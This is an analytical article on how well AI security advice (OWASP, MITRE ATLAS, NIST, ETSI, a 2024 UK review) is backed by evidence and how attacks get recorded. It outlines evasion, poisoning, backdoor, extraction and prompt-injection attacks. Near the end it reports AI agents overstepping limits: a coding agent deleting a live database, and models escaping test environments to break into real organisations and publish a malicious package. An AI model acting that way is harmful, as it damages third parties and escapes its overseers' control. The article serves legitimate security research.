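# The evidence behind security recommendations for AI systems

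## What security advice for AI systems claims, and what would support it

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, data and hardware around it. People attack these systems to steal what they hold, make them give wrong answers or stop them working, and a large body of published advice tells developers and operators how to prevent this. A recommendation is a single piece of that advice, such as to limit how many queries a user may send. A control is a recommended measure that somebody has put in place. A framework is a published collection of threats and recommendations.

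### Who publishes the advice

One of the best-known lists comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its list of the ten worst risks in web applications. It now keeps a similar list for applications that run on large language models. OWASP (2026) describes the project behind this newer list as an open community of more than 30,000 members with corporate sponsors. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (a system with more power to act than its task needs).

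MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' goals and methods with documented examples. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) recommend ATLAS because it is practical, and find the OWASP list clear but short on detail about how attacks work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), a long taxonomy of attacks and defences intended as voluntary guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote guidelines for secure AI development with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that ETSI, the European standards body, built on those guidelines and on a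 UK government code of practice. Google, Amazon and OpenAI have their own frameworks, which ETSI lists among its references alongside OWASP, MITRE and NIST.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a fair sample of the advice. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models. An earlier version had 72 separate items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Most items are a sentence or two long. For example, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components", so that others can check that the components are authentic. The document also requires developers who let outsiders query a model to apply controls against attacks through those queries, such as rate limits. Operators are required to consider the cost of implementation when they choose their controls.

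### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, such as an image, a file or a message, so that the model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that made a classifier misidentify road signs, and printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else.

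Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In one early experiment, researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail too. An attacker with a narrower aim can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Some attackers tamper with the model directly instead of with its training data.

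In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it queries, recording the answers and using them to build a copy that performs about as well as the original. The copy is valuable in itself, and the attacker can also use it to develop evasion attacks. Many of these attacks are easier to design with full access to a model, and they then work on the original too.

Inversion also uses a model's outputs, but its target is the model's training data. Sources differ on how much an attacker can recover. Garraghan (2024), in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, a review for the UK government, describes recreating the original training data. Vassilev and colleagues write more cautiously that inversion yields something typical of a class, such as a face resembling one person's training images, and they treat recovering actual training records as a different attack.

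Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and outside text as one stream, and may follow instructions in the outside text. The injection is direct if the user types those instructions, and indirect if they are in a web page, email or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. In the indirect case, the user may well be the victim.

AI systems can also have ordinary flaws in the software around the model, such as a server that fails to check who is calling it. Model files can be dangerous too, because a file in Pickle, a format common among users of the PyTorch toolkit, can run any code its author likes on the computer of whoever loads it. Kiribuchi and colleagues include this kind of code injection among their eleven types of attack and note that the NIST taxonomy has no entry for it, so the frameworks differ somewhat on what AI security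 covers.

### Three claims in one recommendation

The text of a recommendation usually contains only an instruction, but the recommendation depends on three claims. The threat claim is that the attack happens, or will happen, often enough to matter. The effect claim is that the control reduces the attack's success or its harm. The cost claim is that this reduction is worth the money, time and lost usefulness. Garraghan includes the effect claim in his definition of a recommendation as something that "reduces the cyber security risk" of AI, but he also accepts measures that experts only assume are effective.

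A rough formula makes the relation plain. Let N be the number of attempts a system faces in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the control, q the chance that it succeeds with the control, H the average harm of a success, and C the yearly cost of the control. The control pays for itself if

N × (p − q) × H > C.

The threat claim is mostly about N and H, the effect claim is about the gap between p and q, and the cost claim is the whole inequality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a control cuts an attack's chance of success from 20% to 10% and that each success costs $50,000. The control saves $10,000 a year if there are two attempts a year, but only $100 a year if there is one attempt every fifty years, even though it works equally well in both cases. The formula is crude because it leaves out attackers who switch to another method or victim once the control is in place,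 but we still need a value for N to use it. We can't get that value from counts of recorded attacks without a denominator, meaning the number of systems, flaws or uses among which the recorded cases occurred.

Signing model files shows how the claims differ. A developer computes a hash of the file, a short string that in practice changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Whoever downloads the model computes the hash again and checks the signature before loading the file. Garraghan lists code signing as a defence against backdoors and poisoning, and cites only MITRE for this.

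The evidence that signing catches altered files is very strong because it rests on well-studied cryptography, but it doesn't show how often attackers alter model files between the developer and the user. Conversely, suppose an attacker trains a backdoored model and uploads it to a public repository under a respectable-looking name, and a company installs it. That would be evidence of a threat but not evidence for signing, because the attacker can sign the file too. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the signer released, so a model poisoned before release passes the check. Ordinary scanning may not help either. Vassilev and colleagues write that finding a backdoor inside a model takes new methods, and they cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by the downstream user.

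None of this settles the cost claim. Computing a hash takes almost no effort, but looking after the keys takes more, and somebody has to decide what happens when staff want a model that nobody has signed. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how an organisation should make such decisions, and ETSI leaves them to the operator's risk tolerance.

### Flaws, attempts and incidents

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. A proof of concept is a demonstration, usually by researchers, of how to use the flaw. An attempt is an attack that someone launched, successful or not. An incident is an event in which an attacker compromised a real system or harm followed.

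The difference between attempts and incidents can be large. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state workforce agencies, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In one incident, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same company as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

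Anyone weighing the evidence on software flaws will encounter three public resources. The first, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), is the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. An authorised organisation posts a flaw as "reserved", and after a review the entry is either published or rejected, as Gregory (2024) explains in an article for IBM. A defender can learn from a published entry that the flaw exists, but not whether anyone has attacked it.

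KEV, the catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, is meant to fill that gap. CISA set it up through *BOD 22-01*, a directive that requires US federal agencies to fix the flaws on the list. According to a CISA bulletin, an entry needs a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on a remedy. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* states that how easy a flaw is to exploit plays no part in the decision. The agency's definition of active exploitation, quoted in Risk Based Prioritization's *CISA KEV*, requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. In practice the bar is somewhat lower, because failed attempts also count, even against a decoy set up to attract attackers. Scanning, research and proofs of concept do not count, SecurityWeek reported. A KEV entry is therefore good evidence that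 someone tried to exploit a flaw, but it does not guarantee that an incident occurred. The conditions also suit software flaws much better than attacks that mislead a model. A doctored image that fools a classifier runs no malicious code, and usually nobody assigns it a CVE number.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that exploitation of a vulnerability will be observed in the next 30 days, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*. A score of 0.05 means a 5% chance that someone's sensors will detect an attack on the flaw, not a 5% risk to any one company. EPSS is a machine learning model that draws on data about past exploitation and, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), on the advice of a group of more than 170 experts. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives June 2026 as the release date of the fifth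 version. EPSS data also include far more exploited vulnerabilities than KEV. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, mentions evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month, whereas the whole KEV catalogue had about 1,100 entries when Risk Based Prioritization described it. Anyone who writes that a flaw "is exploited" should therefore name the source that counts it as exploited.

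### Grades of support

Garraghan sorts technical recommendations by whether they come from documented cases in production, laboratory demonstrations or expert supposition. A finer scale helps in assessing the three claims: expert opinion, laboratory test, proof of concept on a live system, incident, and comparison of outcomes with and without the control. The strength of each kind of evidence depends on the claim, so the list is not quite a ranking from weakest to strongest. An incident is far better evidence than a laboratory test that an attack happens, but it is often worse evidence that a control stops the attack.

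Expert opinion is quick and easy to gather, and it is the only evidence available for attacks that nobody has yet recorded. It can bear on all three claims, but readers cannot easily tell what it is based on. OWASP (2026) credits its list to hundreds of experts and to research on thousands of real incidents. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out that prompt injection holds first place despite relatively few recorded incidents. The experts may see attacks that the records miss, or they may overrate a threat that is easy to demonstrate, and their opinion alone is not enough to determine which.

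In a laboratory test, researchers fix what the attacker knows and may do, run the attack with and without the control, and measure the difference. This is direct evidence for the effect claim under the test conditions, which strongly affect the result. Researchers often grant the attacker full knowledge of the model, which few real attackers have. Just as often, they test a defence only against existing attacks, which makes it look stronger than it is. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may succeed where those attacks failed. For the threat claim, a laboratory test shows only that the attack is possible.

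A proof of concept on a live system shows that an attack works against a real product as deployed. Researchers evaded the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training their own model to imitate it and using what they learned against the real system. Others evaded the malware detector of another firm, Cylance. Vassilev and colleagues class both as demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. A vendor has good reason to fix such a flaw, but the demonstration doesn't show whether criminals would use the attack when a simpler method might work. It also doesn't show whether the control works, unless somebody repeats the attack after the fix.

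An incident proves that an attack has happened at least once and often gives some idea of the harm, but it does not show how often such attacks happen. It is also weak evidence about controls, because the victim may have lacked the recommended control, but so may thousands of others whom nobody attacked. The usual inference that the control would have prevented the incident is expert opinion about a case that did not occur, though it may be very good opinion, for instance when the attacker used a route that the control would have blocked.

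Only a comparison of outcomes can test the effect claim on real systems under real attack. Such a study counts incidents among systems that have the control and among similar systems that lack it. Because the number of systems in each group is known, the study also gives incident rates, which can be used to assess the cost claim. Organisations that adopt one control tend to be careful in other ways, so a lower incident rate among them may have little to do with the control. Assigning the control at random would solve this problem, but detecting a change in rare incidents would still require a large trial. If one system in a thousand had an incident each year and a control halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 47,000 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Attempted attacks are more common than incidents, so a study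 that counts how many attempts succeed can use far fewer systems, provided that somebody records the failed attempts.

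## What the 2024 UK review found when it counted the evidence

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the code of practice on which ETSI later built its requirements. DSIT published research and called for comments before issuing the code, according to its *AI cyber security* (2025). Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, with support for each of the draft code's 12 principles ranging from 83% to 90%. This support doesn't show whether the principles work.

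Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University who runs the AI security company Mindgard, wrote the review, dated February 2024. DSIT commissioned it to collect the different kinds of recommendation then in circulation and, where possible, determine how effective they were in practice. As far as Garraghan knew, nobody had done this before.

### How Garraghan chose his sources

He considered English-language sources published between January 2020 and 12 January 2024, plus a few older papers that had introduced or popularised a technique. For academic work, he searched Google Scholar and similar search engines for terms such as "Adversarial ML" and "AI security", then followed up the references. For companies, he used ordinary web searches and visited the websites of firms known to build AI at scale.

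He left out press releases, which he found too vague, and everything from standards bodies, because many standards were unfinished and most were behind paywalls. He did not try to be exhaustive. When several papers offered variants of one technique, he kept one, and he gave priority to papers that measured something, ideally on a system in real use. This should make the evidence in his sample look better than the evidence in the field as a whole, which makes the small number of tests he found more striking.

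The search found 67 publications: 30 academic papers, 18 government documents, 14 from technology companies, four from cross-sector projects such as OWASP, and one news article. Garraghan drew 45 recommendations from them. Twenty-seven are technical, such as limiting the number of queries a user can make, and 18 are general, such as training staff.

A publication could qualify for the review merely by showing that a recommendation exists, so the 67 publications are not 67 tests. Nine of the 45 recommendations have only one source listed, and for five of those the source is MITRE. "Model hardening", which means training a model to withstand doctored inputs, has eleven, but the frameworks often cite each other, so those eleven may represent much less evidence than they seem to.

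A recommendation can also persist despite evidence against it. In model distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, hoping that slight changes to an input will then have less effect. Garraghan lists four sources for distillation as a defence against evasion and poisoning. He also cites a 2016 paper by Carlini and Wagner, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

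### Twenty-three attack reports, seven incidents

Garraghan separately collected 23 reports of attacks on AI "in production", meaning systems that an organisation uses for its work, and listed them in an appendix. Fourteen are proofs of concept and two are red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks a system to test it. He classes the other seven as production incidents. He writes that less than 30% of the reports were actual incidents, but seven out of 23 is 30.4%.

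A bigger problem is that two of the seven involve no attacker. In one, ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The appendix classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but the BBC article that Garraghan cites for it has the word "bug" in its headline. The other concerns Clearview AI, a face recognition company that exposed its source code and credentials through a faulty configuration. Garraghan describes what an attacker could have done with the access, but nothing that an attacker did. Both are real security failures, but poor evidence about how people attack AI.

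That leaves five cases, two of which are identity frauds. In the third, someone slipped a malicious package into the software PyTorch depends on. In the fourth, someone used a program that rewrites code to produce many odd ransomware samples, some of which could not run. These samples corrupted the data used to train models to sort ransomware into families. The fifth is Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot. In a coordinated campaign, users fed it hate speech until it directed hate speech at other people, and Microsoft withdrew it. Attackers misled a model in every case except the PyTorch one, which was an attack on ordinary software.

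The ratio of proofs of concept to incidents in the sample is weak evidence of the ratio outside it, because Garraghan's selection criteria favoured research. He looked for responsible disclosure (telling the vendor about a flaw before publishing it) and for steps to fix the problem, which researchers provide and criminals don't, although he also included cases with no advice. He accepts that the true number of attacks is probably higher, because some victims don't report them and others never notice.

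Some of the 23 are also hard to trace. The source the appendix cites for a prompt injection that ran code on the host computer is a paper that introduced a set of mathematics problems, and the source it cites for a Microsoft red-team exercise is a report on evading Proofpoint.

### The two frauds

Garraghan singles out two incidents as sophisticated and sustained attacks. The larger happened in China. The attackers bought high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market and used a virtual camera app to turn them into video, which got them past the face recognition in a local government tax system. They then set up shell companies, sent invoices to victims whom the system recognised as clients, and took $77 million.

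The other is the ID.me fraud with forged driving licences. One man filed 180 false unemployment claims in California, and the state approved dozens of them. Garraghan gives the loss as at least $3.4 million, but the NIST taxonomy describes a $2.5 million fraud. The prosecutors' announcement also covered a scheme to steal disaster loans, which may explain the difference.

These two cases are the best evidence in the review that attacks on AI can do serious harm, but they support a fairly narrow threat claim. Both groups of fraudsters wanted money and had to get past an automated identity check to get it; neither was after the model or its training data. Whether the second case even counts as evasion is debatable, since a forged licence might have fooled a clerk just as well. We don't know how many checks either system ran, so we can't say how often such checks fail. The appendix lists "N/A"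 under recommendations for both cases.

### How much of the advice anyone had tested

Garraghan sorted the advice that came with the attack reports by the evidence supporting it. In 7% of cases, someone had examined how well the measures worked. In 26%, the advice was taken or inferred from academic work on similar models. Another 27% had advice but no evidence that it worked, and 40% had no advice. He does not give the number of cases behind these percentages.

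The total can't be 23, because one case would be 4% and two would be 9%. He names two cases in which somebody examined effectiveness, and two cases round to 7% only if the total is between 27 and 30. Of those totals, only 30 also allows a share of 40%, which would be 12 cases. The remaining 16 must then split into eight and eight, or 26.7% each. Rounding both to 27% would bring the sum to 101%, so perhaps somebody rounded one down to make the column add up to 100%.

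| Advice attached to the attack report | Published share | Cases, if the total is 30 | Rows in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness examined | 7% | 2 | 2 |
| Taken or inferred from academic work | 26% | 8 | 12 (with the row below) |
| No evidence of effectiveness | 27% | 8 | (see above) |
| No advice | 40% | 12 | 9 |

It is unclear where a total of 30 would come from. Garraghan merged reports of the same attack, so he may have calculated the percentages before merging and the total of 23 afterwards, but this is a guess. With either total, there are two tested cases and a large share without any advice.

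The nine rows without advice include six of the seven incidents, and all 12 rows with untested advice are proofs of concept. This is not very surprising, since researchers who demonstrate an attack usually suggest a remedy, while a journalist or prosecutor who describes a crime has no reason to. Garraghan assumes that most victims did something and didn't publish it. That is plausible, but it means outsiders cannot learn from real attacks on real systems. He puts an asterisk beside measures that nobody is known to have carried out, and only four of the 14 rows with advice contain a measure without one.

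The first of the two tested cases is the PyTorch attack of December 2022. The malicious package had the same name as a component that the pre-release version of PyTorch needed. It collected and sent out the machine's network address, user name and settings. The remedy was to remove the dependency and delete the malicious version. No trial is needed to show that deleting a malicious package stops people from installing it. But this remedy cleans up after an attack, so developers learn little from it about which control would have kept the package out.

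The second case is a 2021 proof of concept in which Antonov and Kogtenkov altered malicious files so that the security company Kaspersky's malware detector no longer recognised them. The recommended measures are distillation, which has an asterisk, and detecting altered files by the artefacts they contain. Garraghan writes only that the reports on PyTorch and Kaspersky "are stated to have examined the effectiveness" of their measures. He does not give the attack's success rate with and without the measures in either case, so readers cannot judge how well they worked.

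### Attack types with advice but no incidents

The seven incidents don't cover all the attack types Garraghan defines, although he writes that attackers have used "all major AI attack types" successfully in production security incidents. His labels for the incidents include evasion, poisoning, supply chain compromise and one prompt injection, which is the ChatGPT bug. He also defines extraction, inversion, backdoors and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety rules. He labels none of the incidents as extraction or inversion, and none involves a backdoor or a jailbreak.

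Perhaps he meant "incidents" to include proofs of concept against live products. If so, extraction appears five times, and backdoors and jailbreaks also appear. But inversion isn't in any of the 23 rows, so the sentence overstates the evidence on either reading.

The trade publication IT Security Guru (2024) also reported, as Garraghan had written, that all but one of the attacks used some form of adversarial machine learning. But the PyTorch package, the Clearview exposure and the ChatGPT bug are all exceptions, unless "adversarial machine learning" covers any weakness in the software around a model.

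Eight of the 45 recommendations list inversion among the attacks they are meant to counter, and seven list extraction. The review has no case of inversion of any kind. The sample is small, and someone who only sends queries to a model may leave little trace, so this does not show that inversion never happens. But the claim that inversion is a threat, on which those eight recommendations depend, has to rest on laboratory work.

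Garraghan was unimpressed by much of the advice on these two attacks. He notes that OWASP and MITRE rely on at least 16 general controls against extraction, covering governance and limits on data. He could not see how some of these would help. Encryption, for instance, does little against an attacker who learns from a model's answers, because the model has to give its users answers they can read.

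### One judge with a product to sell

Garraghan is the review's only named author. He says he used his own expertise to decide which papers had a high impact and which attacks were relevant, and there are no second reviewer's choices to compare with his. He co-wrote three of the papers he cites, and one of them is the source for one row of the appendix.

Garraghan also has a commercial interest. Mindgard's platform covers risks from data poisoning to model theft, according to IT Security Guru. The company has raised over £9 million, according to the UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis*, and it offers his review for download on its website. In the review, he predicts that uptake of AI security products will grow.

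A seller of security may have reason to exaggerate the threat, and the sentence about all major attack types leans towards exaggeration. The finding that hardly anyone has tested the advice could also serve a seller's interests, because a company that tests AI systems gains when customers doubt their defences. Two things support the finding, however. Garraghan published his list, so anyone can recount it, and a larger team with no obvious product to sell came to much the same conclusion.

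### What other reviewers found

DSIT also commissioned *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast. The team began with about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415. Of these, 323 were academic papers and 41 came from standards bodies, which Garraghan had excluded.

The reviewers found the academic work to be experimental but unrealistic. In 60% of the papers on attacks, the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, and in 25% the attacker could easily interfere with its training. Most of the research was about image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate, and the reviewers doubt that the results carry over to other uses. On defences, they write that "no evaluation in the wild has been found," though a handful of studies used realistic testbeds or simulators. They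 found no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic defences.

Some defences come with a mathematical proof that they hold against attacks up to a certain strength. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found these defences impractical even for small models, because training takes several orders of magnitude longer and the model becomes less accurate on normal inputs. Guidance from companies, governments and standards bodies covered deployment and monitoring, which academic papers mostly overlooked, but it rested largely on literature reviews, expert panels and personal observation. Almost no company had reported an attack on a system it had deployed.

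This strongly supports the main finding of the 2024 count. It is also consistent with the two tested cases, because those came from a security blog and a notice by the PyTorch project, while Martinez del Rincon and colleagues were writing about academic papers. However, the two searches covered much of the same literature and ended within weeks of each other, so their agreement is good evidence only about the start of 2024.

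Later reviewers asked different questions. A team led by Nick Race at Lancaster University, where Garraghan is also a professor, used automated methods to sort more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources published since 2020 by theme. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists five gaps:

- ways to verify the integrity of the data an AI system uses
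- the security of the infrastructure under generative and agentic systems (agentic systems carry out tasks with some independence)
- risks to and from end users, for example when they rely on false or malicious output
- the origins of third-party models and their training data
- the safe disposal of old models

Such a gap means that researchers have paid a subject too little attention. It doesn't show how dangerous the subject is, and a well-covered theme may still contain no field tests. But the list does show that some advice goes further than the research. ETSI now has requirements for disposal, although none of the 45 recommendations from 2024 deals with it and the Lancaster team found that the subject still needed work.

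The most recent review, *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), is narrower. The University of Greenwich team screened 14,561 academic records from 2020 to 2026 and kept 43. Broad keyword searches bring in a lot of irrelevant material, so the drop alone is not a sign of poor evidence. It is more suggestive that the team reviewed 172 records from official and industry literature, four times the number of academic studies. The team also analysed GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites where developers share code and models. It found significant gaps in the evidence, above all on "upstream governance", roughly how the people who make and release open AI components manage them.

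A second team's findings therefore support two of the 2024 gaps, the shortage of reported incidents and the reliance on laboratory results. The Lancaster and Greenwich findings on the origins of models and on open-source governance are relevant to a third. Garraghan found that over 40% of the published attacks used publicly available model information or data endpoints. He worried that an attack developed on a public model might also work on a private one, and he found no framework that discussed this risk. Both later teams agree that people know too little about the components they take from others, but neither lists the transfer of attacks between models among its main gaps.

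The main findings of both later reviews also omit two other complaints from 2024, that the advice often fails to match particular attacks and that it seldom explains how to carry it out. They don't include a new count of how much advice has been tested either, so the figure of two cases is still as of January 2024.

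## How attacks on AI systems are recorded, and what the records miss

Garraghan could count only attacks that somebody had made public. For an attack to appear in a public database, somebody has to notice it, work out that the AI component was involved, and tell people outside the organisation. The database's maintainers then have to decide that the case meets their rules. Some attacks drop out at every stage, and the share varies by kind of attack.

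### From event to entry

The number of attacks on record is a product:

recorded attacks = attacks × P(noticed) × P(attributed to the AI) × P(disclosed) × P(accepted).

Each probability applies only to the attacks that remain after the previous stage. As an invented example, suppose attackers steal models through queries 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 20% of the thefts and disclose 10% of those, so 20 are disclosed. In the same year, users trick public chatbots into giving abusive replies 100 times. Companies notice 80% of these cases and disclose 50% of those, so 40 are disclosed. If every disclosed case reaches the database, it will contain twice as many chatbot cases as thefts, even though there were ten times as many thefts.

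Trends can mislead in the same way. If victims began to disclose 30% of the thefts they noticed, the number on record would triple to 60, even if attackers stole no more models than before. We could correct the counts if we knew how often victims notice and disclose attacks, but for AI systems we have little evidence of either.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a little evidence on how incidents are detected. It cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The analysis covered operational incidents in general, not only attacks, and an attacker trying to stay hidden is probably harder to detect than a crash. The figure also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

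It can be hard to tell what part an AI system played in an incident, even when the facts are public. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues public cases involving AI agents, which act through software tools and whatever access people have given them. Kumar, HN and colleagues marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records, although every record has a source and a supporting quotation. A company with incomplete logs may find its own model's role even harder to determine.

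Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 registry entries by merging 115 duplicates. They left out another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source to support them.

### What the databases count

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with submissions from the public. Both AIID and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies around AI, algorithms and automation, accept reports of near misses as well as harm. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm, according to Sidhu and colleagues, but its news monitor also lists hazards. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records flaws in models.

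| Database | What one entry stands for | Latest size |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| AIAAIC | A public incident or controversy, with actual or potential harm | – |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard, built from a cluster of news stories | – |
| AVID | A vulnerability, or a report about one | 40 vulnerabilities, 10 reports |
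| MITRE ATLAS case studies | An attack or a research exercise, told step by step | – |
| AIR | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | 487 records (September 2026) |
| CVE | A disclosed flaw in any software | Over 67,000 new entries in 2026 by 18 September |

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes its AIID figures from a tracker at MIT. They include about four reports per incident, so counting reports gives a total about four times as large as counting incidents. Because press coverage is uneven, the choice of unit can also change the ranking. If 40 outlets cover one chatbot scandal and one outlet covers each of ten thefts, the scandal accounts for 40 of the 50 reports but only one of the 11 incidents. The terms are easy to mix up, and the paper itself describes AIID as holding more than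 1,000 "incident reports" shortly before it gives the figure of 5,499 reports.

They also cite two studies that draw on ATLAS. One counted 500 attacks, and the other, which also used AIID, counted 89 attack scenarios. The two counts probably measure different things.

Most of the 1,366 incidents in AIID are probably not attacks. The collection includes a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that contributed to a market crash. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, linked 320 AIID incidents to companies that make AI products. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, while the categories for model theft and doctored inputs came to less than 10%. AIID offers several classification schemes, including labels for an attacker's intent, but its editors have not applied any of them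 to every incident, so researchers cannot filter the whole database for attacks.

Piao and colleagues warn that AIID over-represents newsworthy cases because it depends on the media and public submissions. Misinformation is easier to detect because it is made to attract attention, whereas a company may fix a technical flaw without disclosing it, and an attacker may never be detected. The invented example above shows this pattern, but nobody has measured it.

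AVID is much smaller, with ten reports. Krawczyk and colleagues call these concrete incidents, but the one they reproduce involved no attack. It describes a real defect in a language model, whose rating of a neutral sentence about a film changed depending on the country mentioned.

AIR separates actual harm from demonstrations more strictly than most such records. Its curators code whether a real party suffered harm separately from how the case came to light. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, and the curators coded the harm as real. They coded another case as a demonstration because researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but no harm to a customer was documented.

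Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%, but this share depends heavily on the mix of sources. Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations account for 285 of the records, and only five of these involved harm. Another 92 records are failures without any attacker, and 87 of those did harm. The remaining 110 are attacks or attempts in the wild, of which 92 did harm. If researchers had published half as many disclosures to vendors, the share of records with harm would have been about 47%, with no change in the amount of harm. One security blog, Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records where a generative system itself took the action, and none of those 75 involved harm. Without them, the share with harm in this group rises from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

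Each database also excludes some attacks. The $77 million face recognition fraud in Garraghan's review would fit AIID's definition, but it would not qualify for AIR, which covers only generative and physically embodied systems. It probably would not qualify for a CVE number either.

The CVE figure comes from SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026), which also gives a projection of about 96,000 new entries for the whole year. The article attributes part of the growth to AI models that can find flaws, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than worse software.

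### What AI companies agree to hear about

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI product usually need the company's cooperation to report it safely. Many companies publish a policy on which reports they accept, and some pay a reward, known as a bug bounty. Piao and colleagues looked for such policies at 264 AI vendors, using data up to August 2025. They found no channel for reports at 96 (36%). Only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Companies that provide models did much better than the rest. Only 8% of them lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

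The policies that do mention AI differ widely in what they accept. The table shows how many times policies placed each problem in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

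These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors accept problems that break a familiar security goal or threaten their intellectual property, and often reject complaints about the model's output. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's security are not separate flaws it can fix directly. Eight vendors exclude problems without a demonstrable impact on security.

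Such reasons may well justify not paying a bounty, but not paying also removes an incentive to document the problem. OpenAI and seven other vendors accept reports about AI through a separate form or address, without a reward. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy, yet it has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection. Only seven vendors explicitly reject all reports about AI.

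The study covers flaws that outsiders report to vendors. It does not measure how often vendors disclose attacks on themselves. A company can accept a report, pay for it and never publish anything, so the share of vendors with a policy can't be used as the disclosure probability in the formula.

### Break-ins that came to light in a developer's logs

Some cases from 2026 show how much the discovery of incidents can depend on a developer's willingness to look for them. An AI model was the attacker in these cases, not the target, but we know unusually well how they became public. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the logs of its own cybersecurity tests.

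Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during testing. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and had set them to break into fictional targets, but a misconfiguration left the internet available. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

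In one case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had installed it. Those systems probably could not have detected that an AI model had produced the package during a test, although Anthropic could determine this from its logs.

This case also has a denominator, which most entries in incident databases lack. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the three incidents took place in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

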